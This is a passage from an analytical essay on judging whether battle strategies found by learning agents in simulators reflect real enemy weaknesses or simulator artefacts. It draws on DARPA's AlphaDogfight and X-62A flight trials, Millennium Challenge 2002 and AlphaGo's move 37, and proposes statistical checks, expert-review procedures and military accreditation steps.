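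An agent's observations can seem modest and still include information that a real commander would lack. Corbett's squad received only its own coordinates and those of its objective, but in an attack the objective could be the enemy squad, whose position a real squad leader might know only roughly. In the battle for the hill, the agent can observe which platoon the gun is aiming at, which no real commander would know. The late decoy works without that information because its orders follow a timetable, but a version in which the second platoon waits until the gun has picked its target would need it. Goecks and colleagues switched the fog of war, which hides unseen enemy units, on and off between their *StarCraft II* experiments. Running a finished plan with and without the fog would show how much it relies on seeing everything.

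Reaction time depends on who or what carries out the plan. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* concludes that, for now, RL is most useful in mission planning as a system that responds quickly to threats, on board a drone or at a headquarters that sends out new flight plans. A drone that runs the policy itself can change course within seconds. A tank company has to wait for a staff to decide and a radio operator to pass on the order, so a strategy that relies on constant small corrections may fail with tanks even if it works for drones.

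Feasibility errors can also make a plan look worse than it is. Corbett notes that a real squad might find the enemy by sending a few soldiers ahead or using a drone, but the simulated squad can do neither. A plan that fails in the simulator because the squad walks into an ambush might be safe for soldiers who scout first.

The law is harder to reduce to a simulator setting. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on the expected harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and a simulator without civilians cannot estimate that harm. A military lawyer can turn part of that judgement into a rule, such as no artillery within 500 metres of an occupied village, but has to review the finished plan for the rest. The effect of troops' training is also hard to model, because exercise records cover only manoeuvres that troops have already tried. If no army has used a plan, the analyst has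 to guess how slow and disorganised a first attempt would be until some troops try it.

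## Live trials and human opponents

A live trial can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Real ground, weather and engines do not share the simulator's errors, so they test premise 2. Real sensors and crews show what a commander would have known and what troops can do, which tests part of premise 5. Human opponents can look for ways to counter the strategy, which tests premise 4. Trials provide less evidence about premises 1 and 3, because a team can seldom run enough of them to measure a small advantage or to test the strategy in many conditions.

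The value of a trial also depends on what the team set out to test. A trial may test whether a controller can steer a real machine safely, or how a tactic, such as a head-on attack, compares with other ways of fighting. To test a claim about an enemy weakness, the trial also needs an opponent that resembles the enemy and is free to respond. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, took learning agents from simulated dogfights to a real fighter, and most of its public results concern controllers.

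### AlphaDogfight

The programme's forerunner was the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition held entirely in simulation. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a simulator for duels between two F-16 fighters, and eight teams trained agents for it. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the final in August 2020. An agent from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five of its duels against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset.

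The agent's five wins against one pilot are a small sample, and the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate starts at 48 per cent. But the agent had also scored 213 kills for 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), so luck does not explain its success in the simulator.

The agent won most of its duels quickly. It turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Aviation Today (2020) reports that the nose cannon was the only weapon allowed. Benjamin Bell, an engineer at Heron, said that before firing, the agent had to determine that its path would keep the opponent inside a one-degree cone for the next three seconds.

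Such accuracy depended partly on what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information". The simulator gave the agent exact data on both aircraft, whereas a pilot in a real dogfight has to judge much of this by eye and can lose sight of the other aircraft. APL tried to make the contest fair by showing Banger similar data in the headset, including the opponent's distance, angle and closing speed. But Banger had to read a display while the agent received the numbers directly, and Bell conceded that this set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage, according to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. For a planner, the bigger problem is that neither side would have such data in a real fight.

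American training rules forbid the winning attack, a head-on gun attack. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a later edition than the one in force at the time, generally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. It also tells pilots to stop a gun attack from ahead, more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, once they are within 9,000 feet. Head-on gun attacks take place between 9,000 and 500 feet, a distance that two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover in under five seconds.

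An enemy does not have to follow these rules, so the agent may have found an attack that American pilots rarely practise against. But keeping the distance is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. If the simulator left out debris, it made the attack look safer than it is. The owner of a cheap drone might accept that risk, though a pilot probably would not.

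Banger had watched the agent's earlier duels and tried to evade its attack. Verdict reports that after four losses, Banger said the standard things fighter pilots do "are not working" and promised to try something different. In the fifth duel, Banger turned sharply out of the plane of the attack and survived longer, but still lost without having fired a shot in any of the duels. One pilot who knew the tactic failed to counter it in five attempts, but a squadron might find a counter with a month of practice.

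The AlphaDogfight trials tested a controller and, less thoroughly, a tactic, both in the simulator where the agent had trained. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek says the agent consistently beat a pilot "in this limited environment". His stated goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots, which did not require the result to expose a weakness in any air force.

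### The X-62A flights

DARPA had planned to test the next agents on small drones, but went straight to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025), the aircraft made 12 flights that month, including some for a separate Air Force programme on fighting beyond visual range.

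In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The announcement does not describe these differences. Analysts would find them especially useful, because flying the same policy in the simulator and in the air is a direct way to measure model error.

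The team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). It sometimes revised the software within a day, and Defense News (2024) reports that it could load new versions during a flight. This is a good way to improve an agent, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the same version. If one version wins 4 duels out of 10 and the next wins 9 out of 10, the combined 13 out of 20 is not the win rate of either version. A team that picks its best version from such results also needs new flights to measure that version's performance, for the same reason that a simulation team needs fresh seeds.

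Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier agents had no rules in simulation on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added these rules before live flight. It also tested whether the agents avoided collisions, obeyed combat training rules and fired only when the line of fire was clear, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

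In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot for two weeks. Some duels began with the agent at a disadvantage. The agents flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to switch between agents and take over if necessary, but they never had to intervene in a dogfight.

Kohler reports that the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. Heron's agent had won AlphaDogfight by coming within a few hundred feet or less, which the safety limits on the flights ruled out, so the flights almost certainly did not test its winning tactic. An analyst who treats the flights as a repeat of the simulated win would wrongly conclude that the tactic had been tested in the air.

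Officials also withheld the win–loss record for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). They published the number of flights, the safety record and the closest distance. Hefron told reporters that the goal was to show that the team could test such agents safely in air combat. The published facts support the claim that a controller can be tested safely, but they are not evidence for or against any tactic.

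The closest thing to a published result is a remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not specify whether the fights were live or simulated, and it is unclear how much the test's structure helped the agent. He attributed the wins to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the AI. He probably exaggerated the gap, since Bell said that Heron's agent adjusted its controls about ten times a second, which is faster than a pilot reacts but far slower than once a microsecond.

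If fast reactions do decide close dogfights, the weakness could be structural, because human pilots cannot react in a hundredth of a second. But the opponent would still have to get to close range. Even an air force that loses every dogfight might seldom have to fight one if it destroys most enemy aircraft with long-range missiles.

### Centaur and later trials

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, an agent called Centaur flew Saab's Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea in a trial of combat beyond visual range. The German company Helsing had trained the agent by self-play. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur controlled the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles.

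Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) says the first two of the three flights were conducted "via a simulator", which probably means that the opponent was simulated. Only the third was against a human pilot, who flew an older Gripen D. The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off the data that Centaur received from commanders. Cutting off the data is the most relevant change to a planner because it tests how much the agent depends on information that an enemy could jam.

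Helsing claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur but gives no scores. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with the agent, said it was "not a given" that a human pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. His opinion is informed, but his company sells the aircraft. The flights are good evidence that Centaur can control a Gripen E using its own sensors. However, they did not publicly test any particular tactic, and flying against a friendly pilot in a Gripen D reveals little about a foreign air force's weaknesses.

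A more recent American trial replaced one of AlphaDogfight's unrealistic assumptions. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The target was a T-38 training jet, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the intercepts as successful. If those 27 were the only attempts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate has a lower bound of 87 per cent.

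The trial tested a controller together with its sensor, and the result supports only the claim that the agent can steer towards a T-38 without being given its exact position. A fighter that jams, hides in cloud or shoots back would be harder to intercept. DARPA has since flown an agent on another modified F-16 and is aiming for long-range combat between several aircraft, where tactics will matter more.

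### Why campaigns are too large for live trials

A live trial of a dogfight needs two aircraft and a few minutes, but Tiger Claw, the scenario in which Park and colleagues' agent found its northern route, has 26 units, many of them whole companies, and lasts five hours. If an army staged that battle once with real troops and Blue won, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for Blue's chance of winning would run from 2.5 to 100 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Repeating the battle would take weeks, and Red's commander would remember the previous one, so the results would not be independent.

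Nobody is actually shot in an exercise, so umpires or computers have to decide who was hit. If they take the odds of a hit from the same firing tables as the simulator, an exercise with real tanks on real ground can repeat the simulator's mistake about the gun at 2,200 metres.

Live trials have artefacts too, because safety rules restrict what participants can do. The US Air Force's training manual allows no more than eight aircraft in one visual fight. Anyone jamming a radio frequency has to stop when a safety message begins on it, so a live trial can't fully test a plan that depends on cutting off Red's communications. The real enemy is also absent, and it may learn the plan if its satellites observe a full rehearsal.

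### Testing one link at a time

An army can still test the parts of a campaign plan that matter most. Suppose it wants to test a plan like the northern route on real ground. The plan is a chain of four links, and for simplicity Blue fails if any link breaks. The percentages below are invented examples of a staff's estimates. Each assumes that the earlier links have held, and the figure after ± is its standard deviation.

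| Link | Estimated chance | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A tank company drives the route within three hours | 90% ± 5 | Drive it by day and by night |
| Red does not detect the tanks on the way | 60% ± 15 | Send tanks past real sensors and operators |
| The tanks destroy Red's guns | 80% ± 8 | Stage the attack against a battery that is free to move |
| Red cannot hold the objective without its guns | 75% ± 8 | Use a simulator or a game with human players |

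Each link will probably hold, but the whole chain has only a 32 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75). The uncertainties combine as well. If the errors in the estimates are independent, then

(s/P)² ≈ (s₁/p₁)² + (s₂/p₂)² + (s₃/p₃)² + (s₄/p₄)²,

where P is the chance that the whole chain holds, each p is the chance for one link, and each s is a standard deviation. The four terms are about 0.003, 0.063, 0.010 and 0.011, which gives an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points for the chain. If all four estimates came from one simulator that flatters the plan, their errors would add up directly, and the figure would be about 17 points.

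Detection accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total uncertainty in the independent case, so the army should test that link first. A driving trial is easier to arrange, but even a perfect result would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose the army sends tanks past the sensors 20 times and the operators miss them 6 times. If the staff counts its earlier estimate as 6 misses in 10 runs, the new estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls to 22 per cent. If the operators had missed the tanks 18 times, the estimate for this link would rise to 80 per cent and the chance for the chain to 43 per cent. If the staff's usual plan has a 35 per cent chance of success, the result of this one trial determines which plan looks better.

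The trial is useful only if it reproduces the conditions of the plan. The operators should watch for several days without knowing when the tanks will come, because they would watch more closely if they knew. The tanks also have to keep up the speed that the timetable requires. A company that passes the sensors at 5 kilometres an hour may stay hidden but arrive too late. Testing speed and concealment separately, each under its own best conditions, would therefore overstate how well the tanks could achieve either under the plan.

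Recording the distance at which operators notice the tanks is more useful than recording only whether they do. Analysts can enter those distances into the simulator and rerun the whole battle, and they can also try them in a second simulator. However, an army rarely owns the enemy's newest sensors, so it has to use substitutes, and its intelligence staff have to estimate how much further the real ones can see.

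The X-62A intercepts were a trial of this type. They tested, without simulating a whole war, whether an agent could work from sensor data, as any plan for uncrewed fighters would require. Failure in such a trial is usually more conclusive than success. If tanks sink into the ground on the northern route, the plan won't work in those conditions, whereas a successful drive leaves three other links to test.

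### Free play with human defenders

The last link depends on what Red's commander decides to do after losing the guns, and no sensor trial can measure that. In a free-play game, people command the defending side and may do anything their forces could really do. Umpires work out movement and losses but leave the decisions to the players. If the organisers forbid Red's best ideas, as they did in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the game no longer tests premise 4.

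Blue follows the discovered strategy as written orders. Some defending teams play without knowing the strategy, while others get time to study it and prepare. A team cannot forget a strategy it has seen, so the cleanest comparison randomly assigns different teams to each condition. If the same teams play twice, they may do better the second time because they have learned the map.

Blue should also use its ordinary plan in some of the games. Otherwise, defenders who know about the new plan can put everything into stopping it without risk. In the two-route battle, for example, Red can guard either the north or the south. Suppose Red teams guard the north one time in five when they don't know the agent's plan, and nine times in ten when they do.

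| Who commands Red | Blue wins in the north (new plan) | Blue wins in the south (ordinary plan) |
|---|---|---|
| A script that always guards the south | 90% | 20% |
| People who do not know the plan | 78% | 30% |
| People who know the plan | 36% | 65% |

The new plan loses only 12 points when human players replace the scripted opponent, so it was not just exploiting a weak one. If it had dropped to 35 per cent at that stage, ordinary human judgement would have been enough to stop it. The plan loses another 42 points when the defenders know about it, so most of its advantage came from surprise.

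The last column shows the counter's drawback for Red. Moving Red's guard north raises Blue's chance in the south from 30 to 65 per cent. Red's weakness has moved to the south because it still has too few troops for two routes. If Blue's chance there had stayed at 30 per cent, the counter would have had no drawback, and the original finding would have been only a flaw in Red's plan. A new plan that still won 78 per cent of games against capable defenders who knew about it and had enough time would be strong evidence of a weakness in Red's force.

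Games with people can detect only large changes. By the formula used earlier for simulated battles, detecting a drop of 42 percentage points takes about 22 games in each group, while detecting a drop of 10 takes nearly 400. Officers from Blue's army may defend as their own manual recommends, so some of the teams should include people who have studied how the real enemy fights. All players also need a reason to try hard, such as a bonus for every win.

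A real enemy may have learned part of the plan, so its results should fall between those of the two human groups. Blue's commander can use both groups' results to choose where to attack. If k is the probability that Red knows the plan, the northern attack wins 78 − 42k per cent of the time and the southern attack wins 30 + 35k per cent. The north is the better choice if k is below about 0.62, and a security officer may be better placed than an analyst to judge whether k is that low.

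## What expert review can establish

Live trials and games with human defenders cost so much that few strategies from a simulator will ever be tested in one. A staff with 50 winning replays has to pick a handful, usually by having experienced officers watch the replays and judge the strategies without playing against them. DARPA planned this kind of review for SCEPTER's best plans.

### Face validity

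A model or result has face validity if knowledgeable people judge that it looks right. This check is quick, and it catches nonsense that an agent cannot recognise. For example, a tank officer would immediately notice a simulated company driving up a cliff.

The purpose of searching for new strategies is to find plans that officers would not have thought of, and such plans tend to look wrong to them. An officer may reject a plan because it relies on a flaw in the simulator or only because it departs from habit.

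The wording of the question put to officers affects how strongly their rejection of a strategy suggests that it is an artefact. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's surprising strategies are real and the rest are artefacts. Suppose also that the officers reject 80 per cent of the artefacts whether the question is general or specific, but that a general question also leads them to reject most of the real strategies.

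| Question | Real strategies rejected | Chance it is real if they reject it | Chance it is real if they accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this plan look right?" | 60% | 24% | 46% |
| "Could each step happen?" | 10% | 5% | 66% |

A rejection on the first question barely changes the original 30 per cent, while a rejection on the second nearly rules the strategy out.

### What experts know

People learn to judge something well when they see many cases and soon find out whether they were right. A gun crew sees where each round lands, and a tank driver finds out within seconds whether the ground will hold the tank. People with this experience can therefore say whether a crew would keep firing at a platoon 2,200 metres away while another platoon came out of the wood, or whether a tank company could drive a given route at night in three hours. Their answers bear on premise 2, about errors in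 the simulator, and on the part of premise 5 about what real forces can do.

Officers get much less feedback on whether a plan would win. Most fight few battles, and nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out. Even a live exercise may teach them little about causes. In a guide to after-action reviews (the Army's structured discussions of what happened in an exercise and why), the U.S. Army Research Institute notes that confusion and stress obscure how individual performance and weapons effects lead to the outcome.

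Predicting a winner also means combining many quantities, which a simulator does better than a person. In the battle for the hill, an artillery officer can estimate the gun's chance of a hit, and an engineer can estimate the delay from mud. But neither could work out unaided whether, given those estimates, the late decoy is better than the simpler plan.

However, experts can judge only what they see. In a replay of the original decoy, the gun's nine misses in a row look like ordinary bad shooting. An artillery officer would probably spot the error only by seeing the 0.1 per cent hit chance in the combat table.

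### The sunken fleet of Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over whether a surprising win was an artefact involves a human strategist rather than a learning agent. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the event as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. More than 13,500 people took part over three weeks, some with live forces and others in linked simulators. The experiment was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly through better intelligence and coordination.

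In the scenario, set in 2007, the American force, Blue, faced Red, the forces of a rogue general in a Gulf state. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report that stayed secret for 22 years, Van Riper (2002) writes that he struck first because Blue's fleet was already in the Gulf, Blue had issued demands with a deadline, and Red's two attempts to open talks had failed. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to aircraft with lights, because Blue could intercept radio messages.

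Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Red launched missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft and destroyed 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

The experts disagreed about the damage. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare assessed the losses. The staff then discovered that the linked simulators had not let Blue's missiles shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which saved only the cruiser *Antietam*. The exercise's control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

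The strike is better evidence about missiles than about small boats. Van Riper's own report lists small boats among several improvised weapons that "had minimal effects" in the exercise, although many retellings feature them. For example, U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), a magazine column based on leaks, describes naval movements, presumably by small boats, that lulled the American ships until a code word in a radio call to prayer launched the attack.

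The controllers restored most of the fleet and continued the exercise. From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could attack them, and it could not use chemical weapons. When Blue lacked the strength to take four defended islands, the controllers told Red to script the surrender of two. Van Riper stepped down as commander and concluded that the controllers had fixed the outcome in advance.

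General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, denied this. In *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing, he explained that the transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours, so the landing could not be delayed until chemicals dispersed, as it could have been in a real war. Restoring the fleet was a reasonable way to let thousands of people finish their work. Limiting Red's choices is harder to defend, since War on the Rocks quotes Kernan promising on the eve of the exercise that Red would have "the ability to win". Neither decision is evidence about whether the missile strike would have worked in a real war.

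### Artefact or weakness?

At the briefing, Kernan described two problems with the simulation that are relevant to Red's strike. The live ships had to use fixed training lanes close to shore, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match their positions. This put ships that would normally have fought from over the horizon within sight of the coast at about the time Red attacked. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because those systems had begun attacking civilian traffic.

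The naval officer's recount addressed neither problem, and it may make the second look more serious. If removing the air-launched missiles saved only one ship, then surface-launched missiles were enough to sink almost all the others, and working self-defence systems might have stopped some of those missiles.

The naval blog post *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Naval Gazing, 2018) adds a claim by the analyst Stuart Slade that Van Riper made up the forces he used, and that his boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blogger finds this account slightly less plausible than the others but sees no way to tell which is true. He also notes that the 752-page official report does not blame the loss of the fleet on the problems Kernan described.

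Other errors favoured Blue. Van Riper reports that Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. The controllers had also barred Red from attacking the fleet on its way into the Gulf.

| Premise | For a real weakness | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The advantage is real in the simulator | An experienced officer still counted heavy losses after correcting one error | Red made the attack once, and the control group counted only four ships |
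| 2. It does not rest on a simulator error | The recount removed the air-launched missiles | The software moved the ships, the staff had switched off their defences, and the boats may have been impossible |
| 3. It holds under other conditions | Ships that land troops have to approach the coast at some point | Short distances in the strait favoured surprise, and nobody tried other positions |
| 4. It holds against an opponent who adapts | Blue's staff were people, and they missed the warning signs | Blue had no chance to prepare for a second free attack |
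| 5. It fits the commander's aims, and real forces could do it | Couriers and light signals need no new technology | Couriers are slow, a simultaneous strike is hard to coordinate, and a real ruler might fear the retaliation |

Premise 2 is the main unsettled point. A new run with the fleet over the horizon, working defences and realistic boats would have shown how much of Red's success survived, but none of these accounts reports one. Even after such a run, people could have disagreed about where the fleet belonged. A reporter asked Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, whether the Navy had not wanted to test fighting close to shore. Cash didn't think that was a fair description, but he asked why Blue's staff had anticipated none of it.

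His answer points to a narrower, better-supported finding. Blue's new intelligence process was supposed to reveal what the enemy would do. Cash said it had "failed" because the controllers could see the strike coming while Blue's staff had no idea. Van Riper adds that a Blue intelligence summary dated 15 July had described Red training for a simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship. Blue's staff failed to act on that warning, whether or not the ships' defences worked. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), which reviewed the event, holds that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it. By that standard, the strike was a useful part of the experiment.

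The dispute has lasted partly because the participants argued about whether the attack would have won. According to Jones, an adjudicator ruled that the attack "wouldn't have happened". A naval architect could have checked the boats' loads, and ships' captains could have said where they would have kept their ships. The control group had a conflict of interest, because it needed a fleet for the rest of the exercise. Its staff could have recorded the losses and then openly restored the ships for training.

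Umpires have overruled unwelcome results before. The U.S. Naval Institute column describes how Japanese officers cancelled the sinking of several of their own carriers in a wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, where Japan then lost carriers. The story is a fair warning about pride, but people remember it because the game's result proved accurate, and they don't retell the cases in which umpires cancelled a loss that would never have happened.

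### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play in such a position. Some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. The program won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

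In Go, evidence could overturn the experts' first opinion because most of the five premises are easy to satisfy. The simulator uses the actual rules of the game, so it has no errors or omissions. Winning is the only aim, and a stone always goes where the player puts it. Lee was free to look for a reply and had a strong incentive to find one. That leaves the question of whether the move beats the alternatives, which strong programs can test by playing on from the same position thousands of times, with and without the move.

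AlphaGo won its 2016 match against Lee Sedol 4–1, so it might have won the second game even with an ordinary move in place of its unusual move 37. Playing more games from the same position, with and without that move, would help show whether it was better. An army can replay a battle this way only in a simulator, and any errors in the simulator could distort the result.

In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo played several moves that looked like mistakes, as move 37 had. These were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost. The experts misjudged move 37, but that is not a reason to trust an agent's other strange plans.

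### Experiments on expert judgement

Active-duty F-16 instructor pilots have assessed computer-controlled opponents in a realistic flight simulator. The opponents flew in groups of four, some with behaviour written by experts and others with behaviour generated by a learning program. The instructors rated both kinds on a nine-item questionnaire. Their ratings were statistically equivalent on six items, meaning that any difference was probably too small to matter by a standard chosen for the test. The test could not establish equivalence on the other three, but this does not prove a difference. The researchers concluded that the learned behaviour was valid to some extent, and that both it and the method of judging it needed more work.

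Including hand-written opponents was a good choice, because a score for learned behaviour means little without a comparison. But the learning method, dynamic scripting, assembles behaviour from a library of human-written rules, so it was unlikely to produce anything as strange as move 37. The instructors also judged whether the opponents were suitable for training pilots. Their ratings do not show whether an expert can tell a brilliant tactic from an artefact.

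AIhub describes a project in which Alan Fern and other researchers asked people to find faults in an agent that played a strategy game, such as predicting that damaged bases sometimes recover, which the game's rules don't allow. When people explored the agent's reasoning however they liked, their success varied widely. The researchers then gave people a fixed series of steps modelled on the military after-action review. In a controlled comparison, people who followed these steps were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as people who did not.

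An earlier experiment tested how well two kinds of explanation helped 124 people with no AI training understand an agent in a similar game. One highlighted the parts of the game that influenced the agent's decisions, and the other showed the rewards it predicted. Only the people who received both understood the agent significantly better than those who received neither.

These participants could take the rules of the game as given and look for the agent's mistakes. Military reviewers also have to ask whether the rules are right. Following fixed steps will probably help them too, but these experiments did not test that.

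Reviewers may also examine wins less carefully than losses. In another game experiment, people worked with several AI agents and saw the results of their decisions only later. They often blamed or credited the wrong actions and changed their behaviour more after bad results than good ones. An officer watching a successful replay may likewise feel little need to ask why it succeeded.

### A review procedure

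A staff could combine these findings in five steps. No published experiment has tested the whole procedure on strategies from a military simulator.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers write predictions before the replay | Strong laboratory evidence that knowing an outcome distorts judgement, but not from military replays |
| They rate the plan independently | Sound statistical reasoning, if their errors differ |
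| They receive an explanation of why the plan won | Game experiments on finding an agent's faults and understanding its behaviour |
| The staff plants known artefacts among the cases | A proposal, based on a similar practice in airport security |
| The staff records dissent | A proposal, supported by cases such as Millennium Challenge |

Each reviewer first sees the map, the forces and the strategy as written orders, without the result, and writes down Blue's chance of winning and where the plan is most likely to fail. Suppose the plan is the northern route from the OpSim study, and three of five reviewers write that the tanks will get stuck in the wadi. If the replay shows the company crossing in ten minutes, the staff knows to survey the wadi. Reviewers who watch the replay first are likely to find the crossing unsurprising because of hindsight bias: people who know an outcome tend to overestimate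 how predictable it was.

**Independent ratings.** The reviewers rate each step of the plan before they discuss it, so that a senior officer's opinion doesn't settle the matter. They should also have different backgrounds. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Five officers who attended the same staff college might have a correlation of 0.6, which makes them worth about 1.5 independent reviewers. Ten such officers would be worth only 1.6. Replacing some of them with an engineer, a gunner and a specialist on the enemy's army would probably help more than doubling the panel.

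The analyst traces the agent's win through the simulator to find the few events it depends on, then gives the reviewers a list of those events with the numbers behind each one. The reviewers say whether each event could happen and what the simulator has left out. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a related method, in which explanations during an after-action review help people understand how an AI teammate makes decisions. A fluent explanation can make a bad plan sound convincing, so the reviewers should rate the plan before and after reading the explanation and keep both ratings.

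Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them. A staff can test its reviewers the same way by restoring simulator flaws it has already repaired, such as checking only once a turn what a gun can see, and mixing the resulting wins with the new ones. If the reviewers catch 7 of 10 of these planted artefacts, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 35 to 93 per cent. If they catch 21 of 30, the interval narrows to 51 to 85 per cent.

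The staff should also plant some sound but unfamiliar plans, such as ones that worked in another army's exercises, because a panel that rejects everything will catch every artefact. Suppose the panel catches 70 per cent of artefacts and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of sound plans. If 30 per cent of the agent's strategies are sound, the panel's approval raises the chance that a given strategy is sound from 30 to 53 per cent. That may be enough to justify a trial, but it is not proof. The true figure is probably lower, because the planted artefacts are all ones that somebody has already found, and undiscovered ones are likely to be harder to catch.

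A reviewer who disagrees with the panel writes down the reason and an observation that would settle the disagreement, such as "The tanks will sink here; drive one across after rain." The staff files this objection with the result instead of averaging it with the other opinions. Van Riper's dissent was detailed, but it stayed secret until 2024, while the official report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful", according to Jones. An objection that includes a test is more useful to later planners because they can run the test instead of deciding which reviewer to believe.

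## How much evidence each kind of decision needs

In the example of planted artefacts, a strategy that the panel approved had about an even chance of being sound. Those odds are good enough for a staff choosing the topic of its next wargame, but an army would want better odds before reorganising its artillery. Armed forces already have a formal procedure for judging whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose, although it was not designed for learning agents.

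### Accreditation for a stated use

The procedure is verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that covers the whole department, accreditation certifies that a model is acceptable for one specific purpose. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), the department's manual for testing new weapons and equipment, adds stricter rules. Applied to the simulator for the battle for the hill, the steps would be roughly these:

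1. The user states the intended use: the problem, the way the user will run the model and the kind of output it will give. An example is "compare attack plans written by officers, with 30 seeds each, by average score".
2. The accreditation authority, which will approve or reject the model, sets the standards for that use. It might require simulated hit rates within two percentage points of firing records.
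3. Programmers verify that the software matches its design. They would catch a gun that looks for targets only once a turn if the design called for constant watching, but not if the design itself specified once a turn.
4. Analysts validate the model by comparing it with what people know about the real world. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how models represent foreign forces, and each service has the final say on its own.
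5. The authority decides, and the staff records the model's version, data sources, assumptions, limitations and risks.

The military standard *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulation* provides templates for an accreditation plan and report, and for a plan and report on the verification and validation that support accreditation.

The instruction also requires the effort to match the importance, risk and impact of the decision, but gives no scale for doing so. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, likewise judge a model by the purpose at hand. They add that planners must often use models or data whose validity is "massively uncertain".

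In the Dupuy Institute's blog post *face validation* (2019), an analyst who has conducted five validation-like exercises complains that validation can mean asking a few knowledgeable or senior people whether the model looks good. The analyst had never seen a report on such a review and says validation reports of any kind are rare. A decision-maker should therefore ask for the validation report as well as the certificate.

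### When an agent searches an accredited model

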